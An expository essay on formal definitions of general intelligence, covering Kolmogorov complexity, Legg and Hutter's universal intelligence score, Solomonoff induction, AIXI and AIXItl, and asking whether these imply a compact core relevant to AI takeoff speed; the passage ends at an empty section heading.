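# Formal definitions of general intelligence and whether they imply a compact core

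## The claim, and what "compact" can mean

General intelligence is the capacity to do well at many different kinds of task, including tasks the system was not prepared for. A chess computer lacks it, however well it plays chess. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) want a definition that applies to machines as well as people, and two attempts at a mathematical one dominate the discussion. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They give each agent a single score, which is the reward it can expect, added up over every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. François Chollet proposed in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skills.

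Legg and Hutter's intelligence score can be defined in one line, and AIXI, the ideal agent that would get the highest possible score, takes little more. Such short definitions may suggest that intelligence itself has a compact core, a small, unified mechanism that would by itself account for most of general intelligence, despite the variety of things an intelligent being can do. The small-insight claim adds that one or a few ideas would be enough to find this core, and that whoever had those ideas would quickly get broad practical capability from them.

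The claim matters because it bears on how abruptly AI capability could rise. If most of general intelligence comes from one small mechanism, a research team that finds it could go from a weak system to a strong one in very little time. Any later improvement to the mechanism would raise performance at nearly everything at once. If general intelligence instead consists of thousands of separate pieces, each discovery adds one piece, and outsiders can watch the capability build up. The forum essay *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* gives this as the main reason to care about the question, because the answer may largely determine whether better algorithms can produce a fast "takeoff", the usual word for the passage to AI far beyond human ability. Another forum essay, *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, presents an extreme version of the abrupt picture, in which a system either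 has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between.

In late 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued about this point in a long series of posts on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of their in-person debate in 2011. Both thought that people could in principle write an AI by hand, and that such an AI would rest on "a few big and lots of little insights". They disagreed about how much the few big ones could do. Yudkowsky suspected that the design of minds might have something like a last gear, which makes the whole machine far more powerful once added, while Hanson held that tools mostly become effective through thousands of small insights. Hanson gave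 a chance of under 1%, and Yudkowsky over 10%, that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning.

Those odds don't measure how likely the small-insight claim is, because an AI might surge for other reasons (Yudkowsky also discussed one that suddenly gets far more computing hardware), and a big insight might exist without letting its discoverer overwhelm anybody. Hanson came closer to the claim in 2011, when he wrote that the key issue was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. To explain what he doubted, he described what would happen if a team found a very powerful one. The team would build an AI that was better at looking for further insights than all rival teams put together. The AI would rebuild itself around each new insight until it was so good at learning that it could start out knowing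 almost nothing and within weeks know more than the rest of the world.

He later said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) that architecture, the overall design of a system, obviously makes some difference, and that the disagreement is over whether that difference is 1%, 10%, a factor of two or a factor of 100. A 10% gain would be well worth having but would change little about when powerful AI arrives. A factor of 100 could suddenly put one team far ahead of everybody else.

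### Four senses of "compact"

People who discuss a compact core do not always mean the same thing by "compact". At least four meanings are in play:

- Short to define: a few lines of mathematics or prose are enough to state exactly what the mechanism does.
- Short to write: a program of few bits carries it out.
- Non-composite: it works as one process, and does not consist of many narrow parts that each handle their own kind of problem.
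- Cheap to run: it produces its answers with an amount of time and memory that somebody could actually pay for.

Perfect chess has three of these properties and lacks the fourth. Its definition fits in one sentence: a perfect player always chooses a move that leads to the best result it can force. A program that followed this definition by searching every possible continuation to the end of the game would need perhaps a page of code, and it would apply the same procedure to every position. But no computer could finish running it, because there are far too many continuations to examine. Chess programs that finish in time cut the search short and estimate which side is better off in the unfinished positions, and making those estimates requires extra code or learned knowledge.

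A function can also have a short definition even though no program computes it. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string, is an example.

The small-insight claim requires more than one of these properties. An idea that one person could have and explain to colleagues should presumably be short to define or to write. Broad practical capability requires something that takes little compute to run. It is less obvious whether the mechanism also has to be non-composite.

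### Program length and Kolmogorov complexity

"Short to write" needs a unit of measurement, and the usual one starts from the Turing machine, a minimal model of a computer that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. Its head moves along an endless tape one square at a time, reading and writing symbols according to a fixed table of rules. An ordinary Turing machine does one job, but a universal Turing machine can do the job of any of them, because it reads a coded description of that machine from its tape and then imitates it step by step.

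The coded description is a program, and its length is the number of binary digits (bits) it contains. A universal machine is in effect a programming language, because it determines which strings of bits count as programs and what each program does. The universal machine chosen for measuring length is called the reference machine.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, which bears the name of the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is the length of the shortest program that produces the object on the reference machine. For a string of bits $x$, Legg and Hutter write it as

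$$K(x) := \min_{p}\,\{\,l(p) : \mathcal{U}(p) = x\,\}$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is the reference machine, $p$ is a program and $l(p)$ is the program's length in bits.

Their first illustration is a string of a trillion zeros. The string is very long, but its complexity is tiny because a very short program can loop a trillion times and print a zero each time. In Python, `print("0"*10**12)` prints the string, followed by a line break. That program is 17 characters long, or 136 bits at eight bits a character.

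A string of the same length that came from a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, and the best anybody can do is write the string out in full inside the program. Legg and Hutter note that one can prove this by comparing the number of strings with the number of short programs. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, but there are fewer than $2^{n-k}$ programs of less than $n-k$ bits, and each program produces at most one string. So fewer than one string in $2^k$ has a program more than $k$ bits shorter than itself. With $k = 20$ that is fewer than one in a million, so nearly all long strings are incompressible.

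Looking at a string does not reveal which kind it is. The first trillion binary digits of π look like coin tosses, yet a short program prints them. Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, has a short definition, but no general method can compute it. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and some of those keep running with no sign of whether they will stop. Turing proved that no program can determine in every case whether a given program will stop. One can still approximate $K$ from above by finding shorter and shorter programs.

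$K$ also depends only on a program's length, not its running time. A 136-bit program that finishes in a second counts the same as one that needs longer than the age of the universe. A short program can therefore require an arbitrarily large amount of computation.

Why should anyone accept a measure that depends on the choice of reference machine? The standard answer is the invariance theorem. Take two universal machines, $\mathcal{U}$ and $\mathcal{U}'$. Because $\mathcal{U}'$ is universal, there is some program $q$ that makes it imitate $\mathcal{U}$. Put $q$ in front of the shortest program for $x$ on $\mathcal{U}$, and the result is a program for $x$ on $\mathcal{U}'$. Hence

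$$K_{\mathcal{U}'}(x) \le K_{\mathcal{U}}(x) + l(q).$$

The same argument works in the other direction with a program $q'$ that makes $\mathcal{U}$ imitate $\mathcal{U}'$. So the two measures never differ by more than a constant $c$, the larger of $l(q)$ and $l(q')$:

$$|K_{\mathcal{U}}(x) - K_{\mathcal{U}'}(x)| \le c \quad \text{for every } x.$$

The constant depends on the two machines and is the same for every $x$. Legg and Hutter add that it will be small for reasonable machines, but that rests on a judgement about what counts as reasonable and does not follow from the theorem. The constant matters more when the thing being measured is small, so a claim that intelligence is a short program has to specify the programming language. Suppose the translating program takes 10,000 bits. That is negligible for a string with a complexity of a trillion bits, but it is ten times the length of a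 candidate core of 1,000 bits, and a change of machine could make that core look trivial or fairly elaborate.

### One process or many

The non-composite sense comes from *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, which borrows from Yudkowsky the idea of general intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains. On the essay's definition, general intelligence is compact if some optimiser works across the problems that the real world throws up and is not an ensemble of many distinct narrow optimisers. (An optimiser, here, is any process that searches for good solutions.)

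The essay denies that AIXI or the programs that approximate it are compact in this sense, however short those programs look. It gives no argument, but a plausible one is that AIXI's short definition describes an infinitely large ensemble of models. AIXI predicts what will happen next by pooling all the programs that fit its observations so far, and each program models one way the world might work. One could reply that AIXI is still non-composite because a single rule governs the whole pool. Both readings are possible because "non-composite" is looser than "short to write", which at least has a formula.

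The essay's definition also requires the universal optimiser to be efficient as well as undivided. Otherwise random search would qualify, since it eventually finds the right candidate in any finite set. The essay contrasts this with binary search, which repeatedly halves a sorted list. In a sorted list of a million names, binary search finds the right name in at most 20 looks, whereas checking names in random order takes about half a million on average. Both methods are a single process and take a few lines of code. Because the essay counts efficiency as part of compactness and other writers do not, it is safer to treat "non-composite" and "efficient" as separate properties.

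In practice, it is hard to tell whether a working system is composite. Hanson pointed out to AI Impacts that a program of 100,000 lines can spend 90% of its time in 100 of them. He thought that in a brain, where everything runs in parallel, the equivalent of those 100 lines would take up about 90% of the volume. A neuroscientist could then correctly describe 90% of the brain as one simple structure following one simple algorithm and still understand very little of how the whole brain works.

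### Learner and learned content

A commenter on the compactness essay distinguished three kinds of agent, which complicates the choice between one process and many. A "simple" agent applies a single process to every task without adapting internally. An "ensemble specialized" agent has a stock of special-purpose processes and can do little beyond them. A "universally adaptable" agent also needs special-purpose processes, but makes them as new tasks come along. The essayist replied that "ensemble" in the essay had mostly meant the adaptable agent. But a single mechanism could make all of an adaptable agent's special-purpose processes, so the resulting collection could be composite even though the mechanism that made it is not.

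"Compact" could describe either the learner, which is the procedure that learns, or the learned content, which is the knowledge it acquires. Someone who takes up chess learns many particular configurations of pieces, and the commenter observed that this knowledge does not carry over even to a fairly similar game such as Go, whereas becoming better at learning games would. The essay's author accepted this only in part, because a better learner picks up the next domain faster but does not immediately become more accurate in all the domains it already knows.

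Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over nearly the same distinction under the names "architecture" and "content". Yudkowsky's example of a good architecture was the human baby, which takes in large amounts of raw data and grows into a capable adult. Hanson replied that a baby also inherits much content through its genes, including what to pay attention to, and that adults then teach the baby explicitly. Yudkowsky said the AI he had in mind would work much like the baby, with substantially less built in at the start.

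Program length gives one way to see what a small learner can and cannot account for. Let $L$ be a learner that uses no random numbers, $D$ the data it receives and $C$ the content it holds afterwards. Anyone who has $L$ and $D$ can produce $C$ by running the one on the other, so

$$K(C) \le K(L) + K(D) + c$$

for some constant $c$ that depends only on the reference machine. A very short learner can end up with very complex content, provided the complexity comes in with the data. The inequality puts no limit on how much data the learner needs or how long it takes to work through them, and the word "quickly" in the small-insight claim depends on both.

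## Universal intelligence and AIXI: how the definition works

Legg and Hutter define intelligence without looking inside the agent, so their score doesn't depend on how much of an agent's ability comes from its learning procedure and how much from knowledge it already has. They based their informal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, on what psychologists' definitions of human intelligence had in common. They left out reasoning, planning and memory because they regard intelligence as the effect of such capacities and did not want to specify in advance which ones an agent must have.

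To turn this phrase into a formula, they had to define environments and goals, then decide how to score an agent in one environment and how to combine its scores across all of them.

### Agent, environment and reward

The agent and the environment take turns. In each cycle, the environment sends the agent a perception, and the agent responds with an action. The perception consists of an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can.

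The definition uses a reward signal so that the agent can find out what its goal is. Building in a goal would limit the agent to that goal, and explaining the goal in words would work only for agents that already understand language, which excludes even dogs. Animal trainers avoid this problem by using food as a reward. In a narrow sense, the agent's goal is then always to get reward, but an environment can give reward for winning a game, solving a puzzle or anything else. A complete description of an environment therefore includes the task.

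Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game played with two 50-cent coins. Before the coins settle, the player guesses how many heads they will show, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is to always guess "one", which earns an average of 50 cents a round. If each coin lands heads more than two-thirds of the time, "two" becomes the better guess, and an intelligent player will notice this after a while and switch.

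The agent $\pi$ is a rule that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions and returns a probability for each possible next action. The environment $\mu$ is a rule of the same kind that returns a probability for each possible next perception. The definition doesn't restrict how the agent works internally, so $\pi$ may be a computer program or a person pressing keys.

What counts as doing well in one environment is less obvious, because reward can come early or late. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 per cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles, the first agent has a total of about 90 and the second has 36. After 1,000 cycles, the second is ahead, with 936 to the first agent's roughly 900.

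The usual remedy is discounting, in which a reward $i$ cycles ahead counts for only $\gamma^i$ of its face value, with $\gamma$ somewhere below 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$ an agent effectively plans about 20 cycles ahead. But any fixed $\gamma$ sets a fixed horizon, and for every horizon there is some task that needs a longer one. Legg and Hutter also wanted a single definition and not a different one for each $\gamma$. So they dropped discounting and admitted only environments whose total reward, over the whole infinite interaction, never exceeds 1. The value of agent $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ is then the total reward it can expect:

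$$V_{\mu}^{\pi} := \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward in cycle $i$, and $\mathbf{E}$ is the average over all the ways the interaction might go. The environment now determines when rewards arrive. One environment may give nearly all its reward in the first ten cycles, which favours fast learners, while another may give most of it later. The bound also puts all environments on the same scale, so none can outweigh the others by giving more reward.

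Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the physical universe doesn't provide rewards, bounded or not. They say that a more accurate scheme would have a separate goal system, which interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly. For their purposes, they thought it was enough to treat that system as part of the environment.

### Which environments count, and for how much

If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov, the champion who lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it. To capture this difference, Legg and Hutter made the range of environments as wide as they reasonably could, including every one whose probabilities a computer can calculate. A wider range would add environments that nobody could run as a test, most of which would have no structure for an agent to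 learn. Games of chance still qualify, because the probabilities of a coin toss are easy to compute even though nobody can compute its outcome. Legg and Hutter add that a computer could simulate every law of standard physics in this sense.

There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter chose the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest of the hypotheses that fit the data. Their example is the series 2, 4, 6, 8. Almost everybody continues it with 10, on the hypothesis that the $k$th number is $2k$. But the polynomial

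$$2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$$

gives the same first four numbers and then 58. It is $2k$ plus a term that equals zero when $k$ is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and by rescaling that term one can make the fifth number anything at all. The data alone never favour 10. Intelligence tests mark 10 as the correct answer all the same, and Legg and Hutter conclude that skill in using Occam's razor is part of what people mean by intelligence.

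The razor can still mislead an agent. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?". The player gets the note by saying "yes" and loses it by saying "no", so by the thirteenth note any sensible player says "yes". Unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who says "yes" to the thirteenth. A player who missed the pattern might survive, but not because of intelligence. Legg and Hutter therefore wanted a score on which agents that apply the razor do well on average, even though some of them fail in particular environments.

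They weigh each environment by its complexity, which is different from its difficulty. An environment can have a very intricate structure and still pay full reward whatever the agent does, in which case it is complex and easy. The complexity $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment's position in a list of all the computable ones. The weight is $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so each additional bit of program halves it. Multiplying each value by its weight and adding up over the set $E$ of all admitted environments gives the universal intelligence of agent $\pi$:

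$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Legg and Hutter use a reference machine on which no complete program is the beginning of a longer one. The weights therefore add up to at most 1, and since no value exceeds 1, the score lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose there were only three environments, A, B and C, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. A specialist earns the full reward in C and none in A or B. A modest generalist earns some reward in all three.

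| Environment | $K$ | Weight | Specialist's value | Generalist's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 5 | 0.031 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 10 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.1 |

The specialist scores about 0.001. The generalist gets 0.075 from A, about 0.016 from B and almost nothing from C, for a total of about 0.091, more than 90 times the specialist's score.

But a different specialist, perfect in A and helpless in B and C, would score 0.125 and beat the generalist. The formula doesn't reward breadth in itself. An agent needs breadth to the extent that the weight is spread over many environments that require different behaviour. Which environments have short programs depends partly on the reference machine.

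### How simple agents rank

Legg and Hutter check the formula against intuition by ranking a few agents. An agent that acts at random comes near the bottom because it cannot exploit even the simplest regularity. Deep Blue also scores very low. Its value in the chess environment is very high, but that environment has a small weight because encoding the rules of chess takes a fairly long program. Deep Blue earns little reward in other environments.

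A very basic learner ranks above both. It keeps a table of the average reward each action has earned after each observation. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the highest average, and otherwise it picks one at random. In one environment, the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one, so the best strategy is to alternate between "up" and "down". The basic learner cannot learn this strategy because its table doesn't record its previous action, but an agent whose table covers the last two cycles can.

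That second agent considers only the next reward, so it does poorly when a larger reward takes two cycles to reach. At a playground slide, for example, resting at the bottom earns a small reward at once. Climbing earns nothing in the current cycle, but sliding down in the next one earns several times what the agent would have got by resting. The second agent therefore rests, apart from an occasional random climb. An agent that adds up the next two estimated rewards climbs, so it ranks higher still.

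The ranking is plausible, but Legg and Hutter argue for it informally and do not calculate any scores. The claim that two cycles of memory are better than one is less certain than it seems. A table that distinguishes more situations takes longer to fill, so the agent with less memory could do better in an environment that gives most of its reward early. Legg and Hutter also say it is usually hard to establish which of two more complex agents scores higher. They do not know how humans would rank, and think it possible that some learning algorithms would score higher than humans, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

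### The best possible agent

$\Upsilon$ can be read as the total reward an agent can expect in an environment drawn at random, with probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, so that simpler environments are more likely. AIXI is the agent that maximizes this expected reward. It keeps track of how likely each environment is given everything it has seen, considers all the ways the future might go, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

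AIXI is older than the universal intelligence score. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter combined decision theory, which determines the best action for an agent that knows the probabilities governing its environment, with Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which supplies probabilities when the agent doesn't know them. Hutter constructed an ordering of agents to reflect AIXI's equations, and Legg and Hutter later derived the score from that ordering. AIXI ranks highest because of how they built the score, so its rank is not independent evidence that it is intelligent.

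### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff, who took part in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that people generally regard as the birth of AI, published his theory of prediction in 1964. It starts from a thought experiment in which somebody feeds a universal machine with random bits, decided by tossing a fair coin. A particular program of $l$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-l}$, so short programs are much more likely than long ones. The universal prior of a string $x$ is the probability that the machine's output begins with $x$:

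$$\xi(x) := \sum_{p\,:\,\mathcal{U}(p)=x*} 2^{-l(p)}$$

The asterisk means the output may continue in any way after $x$. To predict the next bit, one compares the prior of $x$ followed by 1 with the prior of $x$ followed by 0. Every program that has reproduced the data so far contributes to the prediction, and shorter programs get more weight.

Suppose only two programs fit the data. One is 10 bits long and predicts a 1, and the other is 14 bits long and predicts a 0. The first has 16 times the weight of the second, so the probability of a 1 is 16/17, or about 94%. If a 0 comes up, the shorter program no longer fits the data, and the longer one determines every later prediction.

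There is a limit to how often this method can go wrong. Take an infinite sequence whose shortest program has 1,000 bits. That program alone contributes $2^{-1000}$ to the prior of every opening stretch of the sequence, so the prior of the true data can never fall below $2^{-1000}$. Whenever the method predicts the wrong bit, it has given the right one a probability of at most one half, and the prior of the true data falls by at least half. It starts out no higher than 1, so this can happen at most 1,000 times. Over an endless sequence, the method makes at most as many mistakes as the shortest program has bits. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, states a related bound, in which $\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the method gives to the bit that actually comes next:

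$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \bigl(1 - \xi(x_t \mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2 \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(x_{1:\infty})$$

Since the sum is finite, the individual shortfalls have to shrink towards zero.

When data involve real chance, every predictor will keep making errors, so the fair comparison is with a predictor that knows the true probabilities $\mu$. If that predictor makes $E$ errors, Hutter's bound limits Solomonoff's method to at most $2\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu) + 2\sqrt{E \ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)}$ additional errors. For example, if a coin lands heads 70% of the time, someone who knows this always predicts heads and is wrong about 300,000 times in a million tosses. If a 100-bit program describes the coin, Solomonoff's method makes at most about 9,300 more errors, or roughly 3% more. The bound holds for any computable source of data, and Solomonoff's method doesn't need to know the source in advance.

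### The AIXI equation

A predictor only watches, while an agent's actions change what it will see next. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version of AIXI in one line. In cycle $k$, with $m$ as the last cycle of its life, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \bigl[r_k + \cdots + r_m\bigr] \sum_{q\,:\,\mathcal{U}(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-l(q)}$$

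The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is Solomonoff's prediction, adapted to an agent that acts. Each program $q$ represents one way the environment might work. It takes the agent's actions as input and prints observations $o$ and rewards $r$. For a given sequence of actions and perceptions, the sum adds the weights of all programs that would produce exactly those perceptions in response to those actions. A program that contradicts anything the agent has already seen contributes nothing, and AIXI learns only by ruling out such programs. Noisy environments need no separate treatment, because mixtures of deterministic programs can represent them.

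The bracket in the middle is the total reward from now until the end. The part to its left represents planning. AIXI considers every possible sequence of future actions and perceptions. It takes the maximum wherever the agent moves, because the agent will choose its best option, and a weighted sum wherever the environment moves, because the agent doesn't control how the environment responds. Chess programs similarly alternate between their own best move and the opponent's best reply. The "arg max" at the far left selects the first action of the best plan.

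Suppose AIXI has two cycles remaining, must choose "left" or "right" in each, and has three programs that still fit its history. A 4-bit program gives a reward of 1 for "left" and 0 for "right", and two 6-bit programs do the reverse. For the next cycle, "left" has a weighted reward of $2^{-4}$, or 0.0625, and "right" has $2 \times 2^{-6}$, or about 0.031. Looking one cycle further ahead doesn't change the choice, because either action reveals which one is rewarded. AIXI therefore chooses "left", even though two of the three programs reward "right". If "left" turns out to give no reward, the 4-bit program is ruled out, and AIXI chooses "right" in the last cycle.

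The error bound for prediction does not carry over to AIXI, and Hutter states that no agent that acts can have a comparable guarantee. A predictor that guesses wrong sees the right answer and continues, but an agent may take an action it cannot undo. Suppose that a first step to the left leads into an inescapable trap in one environment, and a first step to the right does so in another. No agent can do well in both. Hutter proves a weaker property for AIXI, Pareto optimality, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. In 2012, Hutter wrote that some of the notions of optimality people had considered were weaker than one would like, and others were too strong for any agent to satisfy.

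### Where incomputability enters

AIXI is incomputable because of its sum over programs. One can run all programs in parallel and add each one's weight once it has reproduced the history. The running total approaches the true value from below, but, as with $K$, one can never tell how close it is, because a short program that is still running may later add its weight. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that, similarly, no algorithm can exclude in advance all the programs that will eventually stop making predictions, so AIXI has to include them as hypotheses too.

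An incomputable function may still be limit-computable, which means that some program can keep revising its answer and eventually get as close as one likes to the correct one, though nobody can tell when it is close enough. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, argue that an ideal agent should at least meet this standard if it is to guide practical research. They prove that AIXI with an infinite future, in its original formulation, does not. One reason is that two actions may have exactly equal value, and no finite calculation can rule out a difference at some far-off decimal place. The other is that the original formula for the value of an infinite future assumes that the interaction goes on forever, which makes the value even harder to approximate.

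Both difficulties can be fixed. If the agent may choose any action within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best, and if one defines the value of the future recursively, cycle by cycle, the result is limit-computable. Leike and Hutter also observe that with a fixed lifetime AIXI's behaviour would fit into a finite table, since only finitely many histories can occur. Some program therefore does exactly what AIXI would do up to cycle $m$, but filling in the table would still require the incomputable sum.

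Planning would be infeasible even if the probabilities were already known. With only two possible actions and two possible perceptions in each cycle, the next 20 cycles can go in $4^{20}$ ways, or about 1.1 trillion. Real perceptions, such as camera images, have far more than two possible values.

### The objection from computing cost

Many people would not call an agent intelligent if it needed an astronomical amount of computation to choose a move, however good the move was. Some of the definitions Legg and Hutter collected take limited resources into account. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defined intelligence as the optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. The AI researcher Pei Wang defined it as adapting to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources.

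Legg and Hutter reply that adding a resource limit to the definition is "either superfluous, or wrong". If limited resources are unavoidable, every real agent already faces them and the definition need not mention them. If they are avoidable, and somebody discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. People also don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources used. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human because its brain is smaller. Legg and Hutter treat efficiency, the amount of intelligence per unit of computation, as a separate matter and call it a key goal of AI research.

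Legg and Hutter apply the same reasoning to the philosopher Ned Block's thought experiment about a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every answer in a gigantic table. In their view, the machine gets and deserves a high score if it succeeds in a huge range of environments. Many readers think such a machine obviously has no intelligence, but Legg and Hutter say this does not matter to them.

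This is a consistent position for anyone who wants to measure performance, but it means the score contains no information about the mechanism. A giant lookup table and a short, fast program that behave identically get the same score, so a high score is not evidence that an agent has a compact core.

### The objection to Occam's razor

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments but reject weighting those environments by simplicity. They write that "simplicity" is vague, that people interpret it in very different ways, and that superintelligent machines might differ over it too. However it is defined, they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments or hypotheses are more likely to be true. They point out that the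 simple and the complex exist side by side, since elementary particles combine into galaxies and people into nations. They also ask why scientists should choose a single hypothesis when they could report predictions under every plausible hypothesis that fits the evidence. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) repeats the objection and adds that Occam's razor has no evident relevance to policy choice.

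Parts of this do not apply to Solomonoff induction. Choosing a reference machine makes $K$ exact, so only the choice of machine remains vague. The method also keeps every program that fits the data instead of settling on one. Its error bound holds even when the truth is complicated. A larger $K(\mu)$ may mean more errors, but the predictor still learns. Any single score over infinitely many environments must also favour simplicity to some degree, because only finitely many environments have a complexity below any given limit, and weights with a finite total must become tiny for nearly all the others. This does not show that the weight should halve with every bit, which Legg and Hutter call the natural choice because a bit has two possible states.

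The objection is strongest for missing data, the problem that Dominitz and Manski study. In July 2025, only 67.1% of the households approached for the US Current Population Survey responded. Two hypotheses may make the same predictions about every household that responds but different predictions about the rest, and surveying more households at the same response rate will never decide between them. Solomonoff's bound covers only predictions of data that eventually arrive. The shorter hypothesis keeps its advantage forever for households that never respond, whether or not it is true. An agent has the same difficulty with actions it never tries, because it doesn't see what would have happened. The prior therefore matters more for AIXI than for a predictor that only has to wait for the next bit.

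### What the one line specifies

Researchers still use AIXI to represent perfect general intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) places it at the far end of a continuum, beyond any artificial superintelligence that people might build. Wyeth and Hutter call it a "clean and nearly parameter-free description of general intelligence".

In 2012, Hutter argued by analogy that a single line could capture something as varied as intelligence. Repeating the step $z \to z^2 + c$ produces endlessly detailed fractal images, and all of chemistry follows from a few physical laws. Rational behaviour might likewise have a simple description from which reasoning, creativity and the other traits emerge. He added that most of his claims about particular traits were still unproven.

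Like a fractal, AIXI has a short definition. But a home computer can apply the step $z \to z^2 + c$ a million times and display the picture, while nobody can carry out the AIXI equation even once. The simple part of AIXI is its specification, which states exactly which action is best given a history, a reference machine and a lifetime. AIXI is short to define, but not short to write as a program or easy to run. The $\varepsilon$-optimal version comes closer to being short to write, since a program that keeps improving its estimate of the best action would probably not be long. However, such a program never signals when its current answer is good enough to act on.

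The specification also leaves out everything an agent would have to know about a particular world. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI as its brain. It would have to learn to see, speak and move from scratch, and without a teacher at the start it would run out of battery. Building a working machine requires adding something to the one-line specification, such as the limits on program length and running time in AIXItl, or the much smaller class of hypotheses that practical approximations use.

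## What a computable version costs: program length or running time

Nobody can run AIXI, because its sum over programs is incomputable. Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most $l$ bits and gives each at most $t$ steps per cycle, so every cycle ends after a known amount of computation.

The obvious approach is to keep the AIXI equation and admit only environment programs that respect the two limits. Hutter worked out that the resulting agent would do about as well as one that already knew its environment and planned by examining every possible future, but would take about $2^l$ times as long. Matching an exhaustive planner is a low standard, because a chess program that examines every continuation plays very badly when given a reasonable time per move. An agent that can only match such planners may lose to any good program that takes shortcuts.

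So AIXItl searches through agents instead of environments. An agent here is any program that reads the history and outputs an action. The search therefore includes programs that use shortcuts, as long as they fit the limits on length and running time.

### How AIXItl picks an action

AIXItl has to choose among the actions its many programs propose. Hutter therefore requires each program to output a claimed reward along with its action. The claimed reward is an estimate of how much reward the agent will collect from the current cycle to the end of its life if the program stays in control. AIXItl takes the action with the highest claimed reward.

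Without a further rule this would fail at once, because a tiny program that always outputs a billion would win every cycle. Hutter admits only programs that never overstate. Write $w_k^p(h)$ for the claim of program $p$ in cycle $k$ after history $h$, and $V_k^p(h)$ for the reward that $p$ can really expect under AIXI's prior. Hutter calls $p$ a valid approximation if

$$w_k^p(h) \le V_k^p(h) \quad \text{for every cycle } k \text{ and every history } h.$$

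This can be proved even though $V$ is incomputable, because $V$ can be approximated from below. The proof is easy for two kinds of program. One runs the approximation for a fixed number of steps and outputs the total so far, which cannot overstate $V$ because more steps could only raise the total. The other checks its own claim in each cycle and outputs zero whenever it cannot confirm the claim in time.

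AIXItl has one more setting, a limit $l_P$ on the length of the proofs. It then works like this:

1. Write out every string of $l_P$ bits and read each one as a possible proof in a fixed system of logic. Keep every program for which some string proves that the program never overstates.
2. Discard all programs longer than $l$ bits.
3. Put a timer on the rest. If a program has not answered within $t$ steps in some cycle, its claim for that cycle counts as zero.
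4. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs on the history so far.
5. Take the action with the highest claim, receive the next perception, and return to step 4.

Suppose three programs remain after the first three steps. In one cycle, program A reports an expected reward of 40, B reports 55, and C runs out of time, so AIXItl takes B's action. If C finishes in time in the next cycle and reports 60, AIXItl takes C's action. But if A's plan really had an expected reward of 90 and the program could justify a value of only 40 within its time limit, AIXItl would have passed over the better action.

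Hutter proved that AIXItl is, in one sense, at least as good as any program of at most $l$ bits and $t$ steps per cycle for which a proof of at most $l_P$ bits shows that it never overstates its expected reward. After every possible history, AIXItl's claim is at least as high as that program's. The theorem compares justified claims, not the reward the agents go on to collect, so a program that chooses good actions but cannot justify them could still do better. Hutter doubted that, beyond a certain level of complexity, any program finds good actions without some process of justification, but he conceded that turning the justification into an estimate of reward might take too long.

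He listed two other weaknesses. Some efficient programs may never overstate even though no short proof of this exists. Also, control can pass from one program to another at any time, so each program must be able to continue a strategy that another one started, which chess players find hard when they take over someone else's game.

### What one cycle costs

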